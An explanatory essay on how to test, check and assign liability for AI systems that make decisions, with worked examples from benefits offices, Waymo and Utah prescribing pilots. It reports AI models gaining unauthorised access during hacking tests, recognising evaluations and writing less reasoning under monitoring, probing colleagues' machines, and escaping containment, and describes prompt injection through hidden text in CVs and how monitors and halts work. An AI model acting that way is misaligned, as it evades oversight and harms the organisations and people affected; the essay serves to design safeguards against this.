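Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an average error rate can be badly misleading. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, or one in 47,000, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had about a 94% chance of including none of them. But all three occurred in tests from one outside partner, which had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access when a configuration error had left them online. Thousands of correctly configured tests would have revealed little about how the models behave in that situation.

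The first search also missed a fourth incident because it overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The length of a test can matter too. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found a model retained its instructions less reliably over long runs, which a short test would not show. OpenAI also replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved during internal use, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. Such replays can show whether a known problem has gone away, but they cannot give an error rate, because the company chose only situations in which the model had misbehaved.

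Conditions also change after the test. A recession may bring in many self-employed applicants whose income is harder to assess, or claimants may learn which wording gets a claim approved. Waymo's comparison covers cities with almost no snow, and its benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence of how its cars handle the closed freeway lanes that led to the recall and California's ban.

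### What survives an update?

A clerk who has worked well for ten years will be much the same clerk next week, but a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. The track record then belongs to a model that no longer makes the decisions.

Waymo approves each software release separately, but its crash figures combine every release. Its cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. Human drivers cause about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, going by the rates in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even if Waymo had used a single release for those six months, a release as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of causing no deaths.

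Independent tests can be out of date by the time they are published. In November, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published its assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. The assessment dated from 23 September and covered an early snapshot of the model. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the text.

Evidence of faults in an old version can reasonably count against a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of findings about models' behaviour in hacking tests. An old version's good record is weaker evidence about a new one, since an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had.

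An office need not start again from nothing, though. It can run both versions on the same claims and count how often their answers differ. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one gave the same wrong answer or the answer has changed. So:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of answers that changed

If the old version errs on at most one claim in 1,000 and the new version answers two in 1,000 differently, the new version errs on at most about three in 1,000, plus a small allowance for sampling error. Comparing the versions doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the office can run both on 50,000 ordinary claims and have people examine only the hundred or so with different answers. This method works much less well for agents, which may take a different route through the same task each time.

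### Systems that recognise tests

In December 2026 AISI reported that, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, also gives this figure. It adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected.

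A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audits looked for cases where the suspicion made a difference. According to cheema's blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the audits linked internal signs of test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The blogger complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

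In the worst case, a system behaves differently when it suspects a test, suspects one in 96% of test runs, and never suspects one in real use. Only 120 of its 3,000 clean trials would then show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its error rate would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 40. The trials would be more representative if the system were just as suspicious in real use. The 96% figure covers only test runs, so the office also needs to know how often the system suspects a test in real use.

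A model that recognises a test may make fewer mistakes than it would in use, so the test may underestimate its error rate. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use, and that more capable models will probably hide this better. Employees on probation also know they are being watched, but they are doing the actual job, and it is hard to keep up an act for months. If being watched makes them nervous, they probably make more mistakes than usual, which leads the employer to overestimate their error rate.

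A model that fools its testers can also do more harm than an employee who fools a manager, because the model may decide claims for a whole country. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers intended the software to do this, but a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

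The best defence is to test the system under the same conditions as its real work. An office can feed it real claims as they arrive and check its answers against the clerks' decisions, while acting only on the clerks' decisions. This is harder with an agent that sends emails, because the lack of replies may give away that it is being tested.

### Arguing from evidence to safety

Since a test record depends on so many assumptions, some industries require a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A benefits office might claim that its AI system wrongly refuses no more than one eligible household in 1,000. It would then have to support at least four further claims:

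1. The system wrongly refused none of 3,000 eligible households in a test.
2. Those households resemble the ones that will apply.
3. The office will use the version that it tested.
4. The system behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

A supplier that advertises "no errors in 3,000 cases" has supported only a claim about past performance. Waymo similarly uses its crash statistics to check past performance, but relies on a safety case to decide whether new software is ready.

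OpenAI began working towards safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layered safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A model must now pass one review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

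Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. It claims that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Each supporting claim is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

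Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason, just as layers of checking work only if they miss different errors. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, both the tests of the new models and what the company learned from testing the old ones could be weaker evidence.

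A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe. Someone who gains nothing from approval should therefore try to prove the safety case wrong.

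### How much evidence do we ask for elsewhere?

Employers, medical regulators and aviation regulators ask for very different amounts of evidence.

| | Evidence before use | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| New caseworker | Qualifications, references and an interview, then supervised work on real cases | Training when the rules change |
| Medical device (US) | For many moderate-risk devices, similarity to one already on sale; for the riskiest, usually clinical trials | A new application for significant changes, unless the regulator approved a plan for them in advance |
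| Software that could crash an aircraft | Tests of every requirement, code traced back to the requirements, and independent checks | Analysis of what the change affects, and new tests of those parts |

For an AI system that decides claims for a whole state, the rules for medical devices are a better model than the way employers test caseworkers. No employer tests a caseworker on 3,000 claims, which is reasonable because employers have long experience of how people go wrong and a bad hire affects one caseload. We lack that experience with AI systems, and a bad system could affect claims across the state. Medical device rules require more evidence when a failure would do more harm, and a pass for one version of a product does not cover a changed version.

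Aviation regulators judge software by how its developers wrote and checked it, rather than by a measured failure rate, because nobody could measure a rate as low as the one needed. This approach is hard to apply to an AI model because engineers cannot trace its trained behaviour line by line to written requirements. Where failure must be almost impossible, it is safer to add a control that can override the model and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, such as a fixed limit on payments.

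## How should checks on automated decisions be designed?

When a benefits office automates its decisions, the right check for each kind depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the office could undo it, how many people a fault in the system would affect before anyone noticed, and how hard the decision is to verify.

### Sorting the decisions

With those facts in hand, the office can apply four rules in order:

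1. If an exact check exists, run it on every decision.
2. If a mistake could do severe harm that nobody can undo, have a person review every decision before it takes effect.
3. If the office can undo a mistake but might never hear about it, review a random sample of decisions afterwards.
4. If the people affected will notice a mistake, and the office can correct it quickly and cheaply, rely on them to appeal.

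An exact check covers only what a program can test, so a decision that passes one may still need another kind of check. Some typical decisions might sort like this:

| Decision | What happens if it is wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating an award from agreed figures | The household gets too much or too little | Exact rule, applied to every award |
| Ending a household's food aid | A family may go hungry before anyone corrects the mistake | Human review before the decision takes effect |
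| Renewing an award when nothing has changed | The office may overpay for months, and the family has little reason to complain | Random sample afterwards |
| Choosing an interview time | The claimant cannot attend and asks for another time | Correction on request |

Work is much easier to check in some fields than in others. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in software surface quickly because programs can test the output, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. They add that early errors in a long plan compound with every later step. If an agent will spend a week on a case, someone should therefore check its plan on the first day.

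An office can sometimes reduce the harm a mistaken decision would do instead of adding more checks. For example, if it keeps paying a household's food aid until any appeal is over, it can correct a mistaken decision to end the aid before the family loses any money. It will also pay some families who do not qualify, but it can estimate that cost in advance.

### How many people does a fault affect?

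Suppose an office makes 5,000 automated decisions a day, and an update introduces a fault that makes 3% of them wrong. At the end of each day, reviewers examine a random sample of 100 decisions. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected case is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If reviewers spot only 70% of the errors in front of them, the chance that they recognise at least one is lower:

1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

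By then the fault has affected 150 people. The reviewers miss it about one time in eight, and it then affects another 150 the next day. If they took their sample of 100 once a week instead, the fault would affect 750 people before they could find it.

Reviewing cases throughout the day would help. Each decision has a 2% chance of landing in the sample, and reviewers spot 70% of the errors they see. On average:

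people affected before reviewers recognise an error ≈ 1 / (share of decisions reviewed × catch rate)

Here that is 1 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 71 people. A rarer fault affects the same number on average, but takes longer to do so.

However, one wrong decision does not show that the system has a new fault, because it also makes ordinary mistakes. If it normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, reviewers will find at least one error on about half of all days, and an office that halted the system at every error would halt it that often. If the office waits for three errors in one day's sample, it will halt the system needlessly only about once in six weeks, but its chance of catching the new fault on the first day drops to about 53%. Reviewers can improve on this by recording the cause of each error, since two errors with the same unusual cause are much better evidence of a fault than two unrelated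 ones.

A cap on volume reduces the harm without making the fault harder to find. If the system may make only 1,000 decisions before someone reviews a sample, the fault affects 30 people rather than 150. Gradual release reduces the harm further. If the new version handles 5% of cases while the old version handles the rest, the new version makes 250 decisions on the first day and gets seven or eight wrong. A sample of 100 still has about a 90% chance of revealing an affected case, because that chance depends mainly on the size of the sample.

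The office also needs to limit how fast an AI system makes decisions. The system could make a day's decisions in a few minutes, before a reviewer had opened any of the files.

None of this helps the seven or eight people who got the wrong decision. The office can pay them and apologise if the mistake delayed their food money, but if the system had stopped a patient's insulin, a correction the next day might come too late. Sampling 2% of decisions also gives any single mistake a 98% chance of going unreviewed. Decisions that could cause severe, irreversible harm should therefore be checked before they take effect. Even then, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would miss 45 of the 150, so the system also needs firm limits on what it can do.

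### Controls suited to machines

Several controls work better on software than on staff because an office can restrict a program far more tightly than it can restrict a clerk, and can stop or replace the program immediately.

| Control | What it protects against | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | Actions the system has no reason to take, whether through error or attack | Wrong decisions within its permissions |
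| Caps on volume and speed | Faults that spread faster than reviewers can work | A single disastrous decision |
| Gradual release | Common faults in a new version | Rare faults, and faults in kinds of case that come up only later |
| Automatic halt | Further harm after a monitor raises an alarm | Anything the monitor overlooks, and harm already done |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A bad update | Decisions that the bad version has already made |
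| Tamper-resistant log | Lost or altered evidence | False information that went into the log in the first place |
| Independent audit | A system or supplier that vouches for its own work | Errors outside the sample, or ones the auditor also makes |
| Notice and appeal | Mistakes that claimants can recognise | Mistakes in a claimant's favour, or ones nobody notices |

Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* advises companies never to let AI decide who or what gets access to a system. An ordinary program should make that decision, because a language model can mistake the material it is processing for instructions. Some job applicants exploit this by adding white text on a white background to their CVs, telling any AI that reads them to describe the applicant as an excellent fit. A claimant could hide a similar message in a letter to a benefits office, and the model might follow it,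 which is another reason to keep payment limits outside the model. Microsoft also recommends "least agency", which means giving an AI system only the tools it needs for its job.

OpenAI's experience with agents that work on its own computers shows why monitoring is not enough. When the company replayed past misbehaviour, its improved monitor still missed some incidents, all of which OpenAI judged to be low-severity. In one, the model explored other machines its user was running and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. In another, after its commands stopped responding, the model ran a command that forcibly ends every process it has permission to end. The damage such a command can do depends on the model's permissions, whether or not a monitor notices it.

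Software engineers can often repair a bad change by restoring the previous version of the code, but this works less well for decisions about people. An office that restores an earlier model still has to find everyone the faulty version treated wrongly, so it needs a log of which version made each decision, what information it used and what it decided.

The AI system should not be able to edit that log. One safeguard is to store each entry with a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, the code stored with the next one will no longer match it. A second copy, held by someone else, protects against someone rewriting the whole log.

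An office can also set its system to halt automatically when the number of refusals passes a limit, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose the system normally refuses 20% of claims, or about 1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about 28 if the decisions are independent. A fault that wrongly refuses another 3% of claimants raises the total to 1,150, more than five standard deviations above normal. A program could detect this and stop the system before anyone had reviewed a case. Refusals also rise and fall with the economy, so the office would have to base the limit on its own records. The halt would miss a fault that produced as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals.

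### Stopping a system in 35 seconds

Mechanisms for halting an automated system can fail when someone needs them. In an OpenAI incident, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the agent's run continued for about two and a half hours after a person saw the alert. The automatic shutdown had failed, and somebody eventually stopped the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

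The company now has a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model it is watching. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends its identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
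3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The model cannot bypass this check by producing persuasive text, because the check runs outside the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, but the company's public products have separate arrangements.

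The 35 seconds start when a person or system decides to stop the job, so Control Room cannot make up for a monitor that detects a problem too late or not at all. It also does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email, and programs the agent has started may keep running.

For the benefits office, a reliable halt matters more than a very fast one. At 5,000 decisions over an eight-hour day, the system makes about six decisions in 35 seconds and more than 1,500 in two and a half hours. The fault would make about 47 of those 1,500 wrong. If reviewers look at their sample only at the end of the day, cutting the time it takes to halt the system from five minutes to 35 seconds would hardly help.

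Refusing every request is a sensible default for a research laboratory, where the main harm is lost time. In a benefits office, it could leave thousands of families without money. A better default there would be to stop all new refusals and reductions, continue existing payments, and have clerks ready to take urgent cases. The office should rehearse this, since an untested halt may not work.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

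Staged autonomy means loosening the review of a system in steps as its record grows. Utah is trying it with AI that prescribes medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax particular state rules for a limited time. Under a one-year agreement, Nolla Health can use AI to issue new acne prescriptions.

In the pilot described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It offers creams and other treatments for the skin but no pills, and it does not treat severe acne. These limits apply from the start and rule out the most dangerous mistakes, however the AI performs.

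For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample.

Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions. It describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a physician. A fault could continue about four times as long between monthly samples as between weekly ones.

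To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These requirements are useful but fairly weak as evidence. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI passes, yet the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the true rate at up to 3%, or up to 0.6% if there are none in 500. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, which is slightly above the target. Agreement also does not prove that a prescription is right, since a physician who sees the AI's choice first may just accept it.

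Utah sets a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI can only renew existing prescriptions and cannot change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%, before monthly random samples begin. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would support an upper limit of about 1.6% on the disagreement rate, which is much better evidence than Nolla's first stage can provide.

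In Nolla's third stage, if physicians reviewed 10% of cases and caught 70% of the faults in them, a fault would affect about 14 patients before a physician recognised one case, plus any whom the AI treated while the sample waited for review. That seems acceptable for a mild cream, but much harder to accept for drugs that could damage the liver.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, objects that pilots like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Sampling is episodic, but the strength of the objection depends on how much harm an unreviewed mistake can do and whether anyone would notice it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a harder case in a letter about Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. They might have no side effects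 to report, and a reviewer who compares the renewal with the old prescription would find no discrepancy.

The board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

A staged plan should also include rules for when review becomes stricter again. The system should return to an earlier stage after it makes a serious mistake, when the model is updated, or when it is used for a new group of patients. Otherwise, it could remain under lighter review because an older version did well on easier cases.

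### Who checks the checkers?

Utah's government supervises these companies through layered checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must work with the agency that regulates the industry to approve a pilot, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public-health experience examine each proposal. The company must also supply a demonstration version that the office can try to break, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Even so, the medical board complained that nobody had consulted it before the Doctronic agreement.

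After launch, the state depends heavily on what the companies tell it. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, when physicians were still authorising every prescription, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had given the office two monthly reports, including its own analysis of cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The reports rated the risk in these cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. A separate team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefits from the pilot.

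A company may report honestly and still overlook its own errors. Someone else should therefore draw the audit sample directly from the log, so that neither the company nor its AI chooses which cases the auditor sees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, at least allows this kind of scrutiny by letting the company give state-vetted auditors user data with the patients' identities removed. An auditor who uses AI should also avoid a model that makes the same mistakes as the one under review.

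### Notice and appeal

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the claimant recognises it, decides to challenge it and wins. So:

share of errors that appeals correct = share noticed × share of those appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

An appeal corrects an error only if the affected person notices the error, appeals, and wins. If 70% of cases pass each of these steps, appeals correct only about a third of errors. An office that counts only the appeals it hears would see a 70% success rate and might think the process was working well.

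The most useful improvement is often a notice that gives the specific reason for the decision. A family told only "Your claim does not meet the requirements" has nothing to challenge. If the office has counted someone else's wages, the family can see the mistake at once in a notice that reads "We refused your claim because we recorded monthly earnings of $3,400 from this employer." The notice should also state that an automated system made the decision, how to reach a person who can change it, and the deadline for doing so.

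Some people will not appeal even then, because they are ill, do not read the language well or assume that the computer is right. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's patients can ask for human review at any time, and its AI must refer them to a clinician if it detects warning signs such as severe side effects. The automatic referral helps people who would not ask, but it depends on the AI detecting the warning sign, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard for someone at risk.

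Appeals also provide information about the system. If five claimants complain about the same employer's records in one week, the office may have found a fault that its random sample missed.

### What if the checks cost more than automation saves?

If a person has to review everything, an office may wonder why it bought the system. Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour, a clerk needs 20 minutes to decide a claim, and the AI system costs $0.50 per claim. For 5,000 claims a day:

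| Arrangement | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Clerks decide every claim | $50,000 |
| AI decides, with no review | $2,500 |
| AI decides, and staff spend 25 minutes on each of 100 claims | $3,750 |
| AI decides, and staff spend 5 minutes on every claim | $15,000 |
| AI decides, and staff spend 20 minutes on every claim | $52,500 |

Checking a sample of decisions uses up very little of the saving from automation, and even a short review of every claim leaves most of it. But if checking a decision properly takes as long as making it, the AI system only adds to the cost, so the office should leave the decision to clerks and perhaps use AI to gather the documents they need.

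Comparing the cost of catching an error with the harm it would cause also helps show where full review is worthwhile. In the earlier example of five-minute reviews, staff needed about 12 hours to catch each error, which would cost about $360 at $30 an hour. That is too much if the average error costs $300, but worth paying if a family could lose its home. This is another reason to sort decisions by harm instead of reviewing them all equally.

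Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds, which is too little for a careful review of every renewal. Under the company's plan, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. If the fees from all renewals went towards reviewing that 10%, they would pay for 16 minutes per review. Commercial pressure favours sampling, so the company should have to show that sampling is safe enough for each class of drug.

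Automated monitoring can be expensive too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's safeguards add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the models they monitor. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing the monitoring covers. In the benefits office, a similar computing overhead would add about $0.10 per claim, compared with the $10 it costs for a clerk to decide one.

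The office should include the cost of mistakes in the same calculation. Reviewing nothing saves $1,250 a day compared with sampling 100 claims. If the new fault then runs for a month of 21 working days, it affects 3,150 people instead of about 170. At $300 each, the extra errors cost about $894,000, while the office saves $26,250 on reviewers. Much of that cost would fall on the claimants and never appear in the office's budget.

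## Who is liable when an AI system errs, and by what standard?

When an office's checks miss an error, liability law decides whether the office pays for the harm or the victim bears it. Courts already use both approaches compared so far. In some cases a court asks only whether someone took reasonable care, which leaves room for honest mistakes. In others it asks whether a product was safe enough, however careful its maker was.

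### One error, three rules

Suppose a clinic's AI system renews a prescription for a drug that reacts badly with another on the patient's record, and the combination damages her liver. Any competent doctor would have noticed the conflict. But the clinic had tested the system and audited its work, and the maker had followed industry best practice.

*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care. Since a well-known American case in 1947, some courts have weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Leaving it out is careless if:

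cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a pharmacist could check each renewal for $4. If the checks would prevent a $500,000 injury once in 50,000 renewals, each check saves $10 on average, and the clinic ought to pay for it. If they would prevent such an injury only once in 500,000 renewals, each check saves $1 on average, and the clinic can reasonably skip them. The rare patient who is then injured gets nothing from the clinic, because it was not careless.

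Under *product liability*, usually called strict liability, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product hurts someone, even if the manufacturer took every care. An injury alone does not prove a defect, since a good medicine can have side effects. American courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which makes the test less strict and closer to negligence.

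*Employer's liability* makes a company pay for careless acts that its employees commit in their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. An AI system is not an employee, so this rule applies only if a court treats the system like one.

| Rule | Question for the court | Likely result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the clinic take reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the system? | It did, so she loses |
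| Product liability | Was the system less safe than people are entitled to expect? | She has a good case against the maker, because the system missed an obvious conflict |
| Employer's liability | Would a competent doctor have avoided the mistake? | Yes, so the clinic pays if the court treats the system like staff |

If an employed doctor had made the same mistake, the clinic would have had to pay. It could therefore reduce its liability by replacing doctors with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that this should not be possible, and that using an AI agent instead of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes to others.

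### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot and lost. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

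Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

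The tribunal applied a negligence standard, under which a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. It did not say how accurate a chatbot has to be. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal had no evidence of care to weigh. An airline that could prove its chatbot was right 99.9% of the time, and that it corrected errors quickly, might do better. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. Even so, we would expect the same result if an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer over the phone.

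### Should a safer machine face a gentler rule?

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that strict liability can discourage companies from using machines that are safer than people. Suppose a taxi company's drivers injure 100 people a year, at a cost of $100,000 each, and were careless in 60 of the cases. Under a negligence standard, the company pays for those 60, or $6 million. A driverless fleet would injure only 70 people, but under strict liability the company would pay for all 70, or $7 million, which is $1 million more than it pays now.

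Abbott would let a supplier avoid strict liability by proving that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then ask whether the machine's act was careless, as it would for a human driver, and ignore how well the company had designed the machine. If a careful driver would have avoided 40 of the 70 injuries, the supplier would pay $4 million. The rule would cover only work that a person could have done, so it would apply to a taxi's driving software but not its engine.

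The other 30 victims would get nothing, even though the company could have compensated them. Abbott expects most people would rather avoid an injury than improve their chance of compensation for one. This reply is fair if strict liability would keep the safer fleet off the road. In the example, that happens only if the fleet injures more than 60 people. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, the fleet would injure about 18 people and the company would pay $1.8 million, so strict liability would not stop it from switching. Abbott's proposal therefore matters most for machines only slightly safer than people.

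Under Abbott's rule, a supplier could still be liable for an AI system that is safer on average. If a driverless car entered a closed freeway lane and hit someone, a court could find the act careless because a careful driver would have stayed out, no matter how good the car's overall record was.

Under the second half of Abbott's proposal, once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done. A driver who hit a child could be liable even if no human could have braked in time. Negligence law already holds people to the ordinary standard even when they cannot meet it. In a 1919 Minnesota case, *Roberts v. Ring*, a court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because an ordinary driver could have stopped. Abbott's rule would put everyone in that driver's position,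 still allowed to drive but liable for accidents a computer would have avoided.

A court would struggle to apply this part. It would have to work out what "a computer" would have done on that road at that moment, and the answer may depend on the company and the software version.

*Just Strict Liability*, in the Cardozo Law Review, takes the opposite view from Abbott. It argues that people owe each other care, and that someone fails to provide it by handing the work to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human would. On this view, that person should compensate anyone the machine harms, even if using it was reasonable.

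*Liability for Robots* makes a third proposal, in which operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence and manufacturers pay for the rest. Manufacturers would then gain from research that prevents accidents involving no negligence. The argument comes from economic theory, and its prediction that unsafe technology would leave the market is untested. But a very safe machine causes few such accidents, so compensating the victims seems better than denying them compensation to encourage a switch to the machine that would happen anyway.

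### Errors without intentions

Some laws make liability depend on what a person knew or intended, and these laws are hard to apply when a program did the work. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. If a language model makes up a crime and attributes it to a public figure, the model has no knowledge in the sense this rule requires, so perhaps nobody is liable.

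Ayres and Balkin would decide liability by objective standards, which concern conduct rather than thoughts. Where the law requires intent, courts would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care, and the duty would be higher where the law already demands more of people, as it does of trustees. Someone who uses a badly trained program would be in a similar position to an employer who fails to train staff.

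Holding AI companies liable for defamation when they design their models carelessly would be stricter than the rule for people. A journalist who carelessly gets a fact about a senator wrong is protected, but an equally careless AI company would not be. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the journalist is protected because people who fear a lawsuit may stay silent about matters of public interest, while a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. However, the company does fear lawsuits, and it might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would be a loss to readers.

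A standard of reasonable care still leaves some victims without a remedy. In 2023 a radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, in part because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

Users have duties too. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that anyone who publishes a model's output should take reasonable steps to verify it, because models invented things too often to be trusted. They expected that some models might eventually err rarely enough for users to reasonably rely on them. The law would then require more or less checking depending on the system's error rate, so a company that had measured the rate could more easily defend checking less.

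### Which agent did it?

All these rules assume that a court can find out whose system caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

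Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. *Thin identity* means linking each action to a responsible person or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* means telling the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with stable goals. They think the law will need thick identity as well, because nobody can supervise every decision a long-running agent makes. A capable agent will avoid behaviour that leads to a penalty that hinders its goals, but only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

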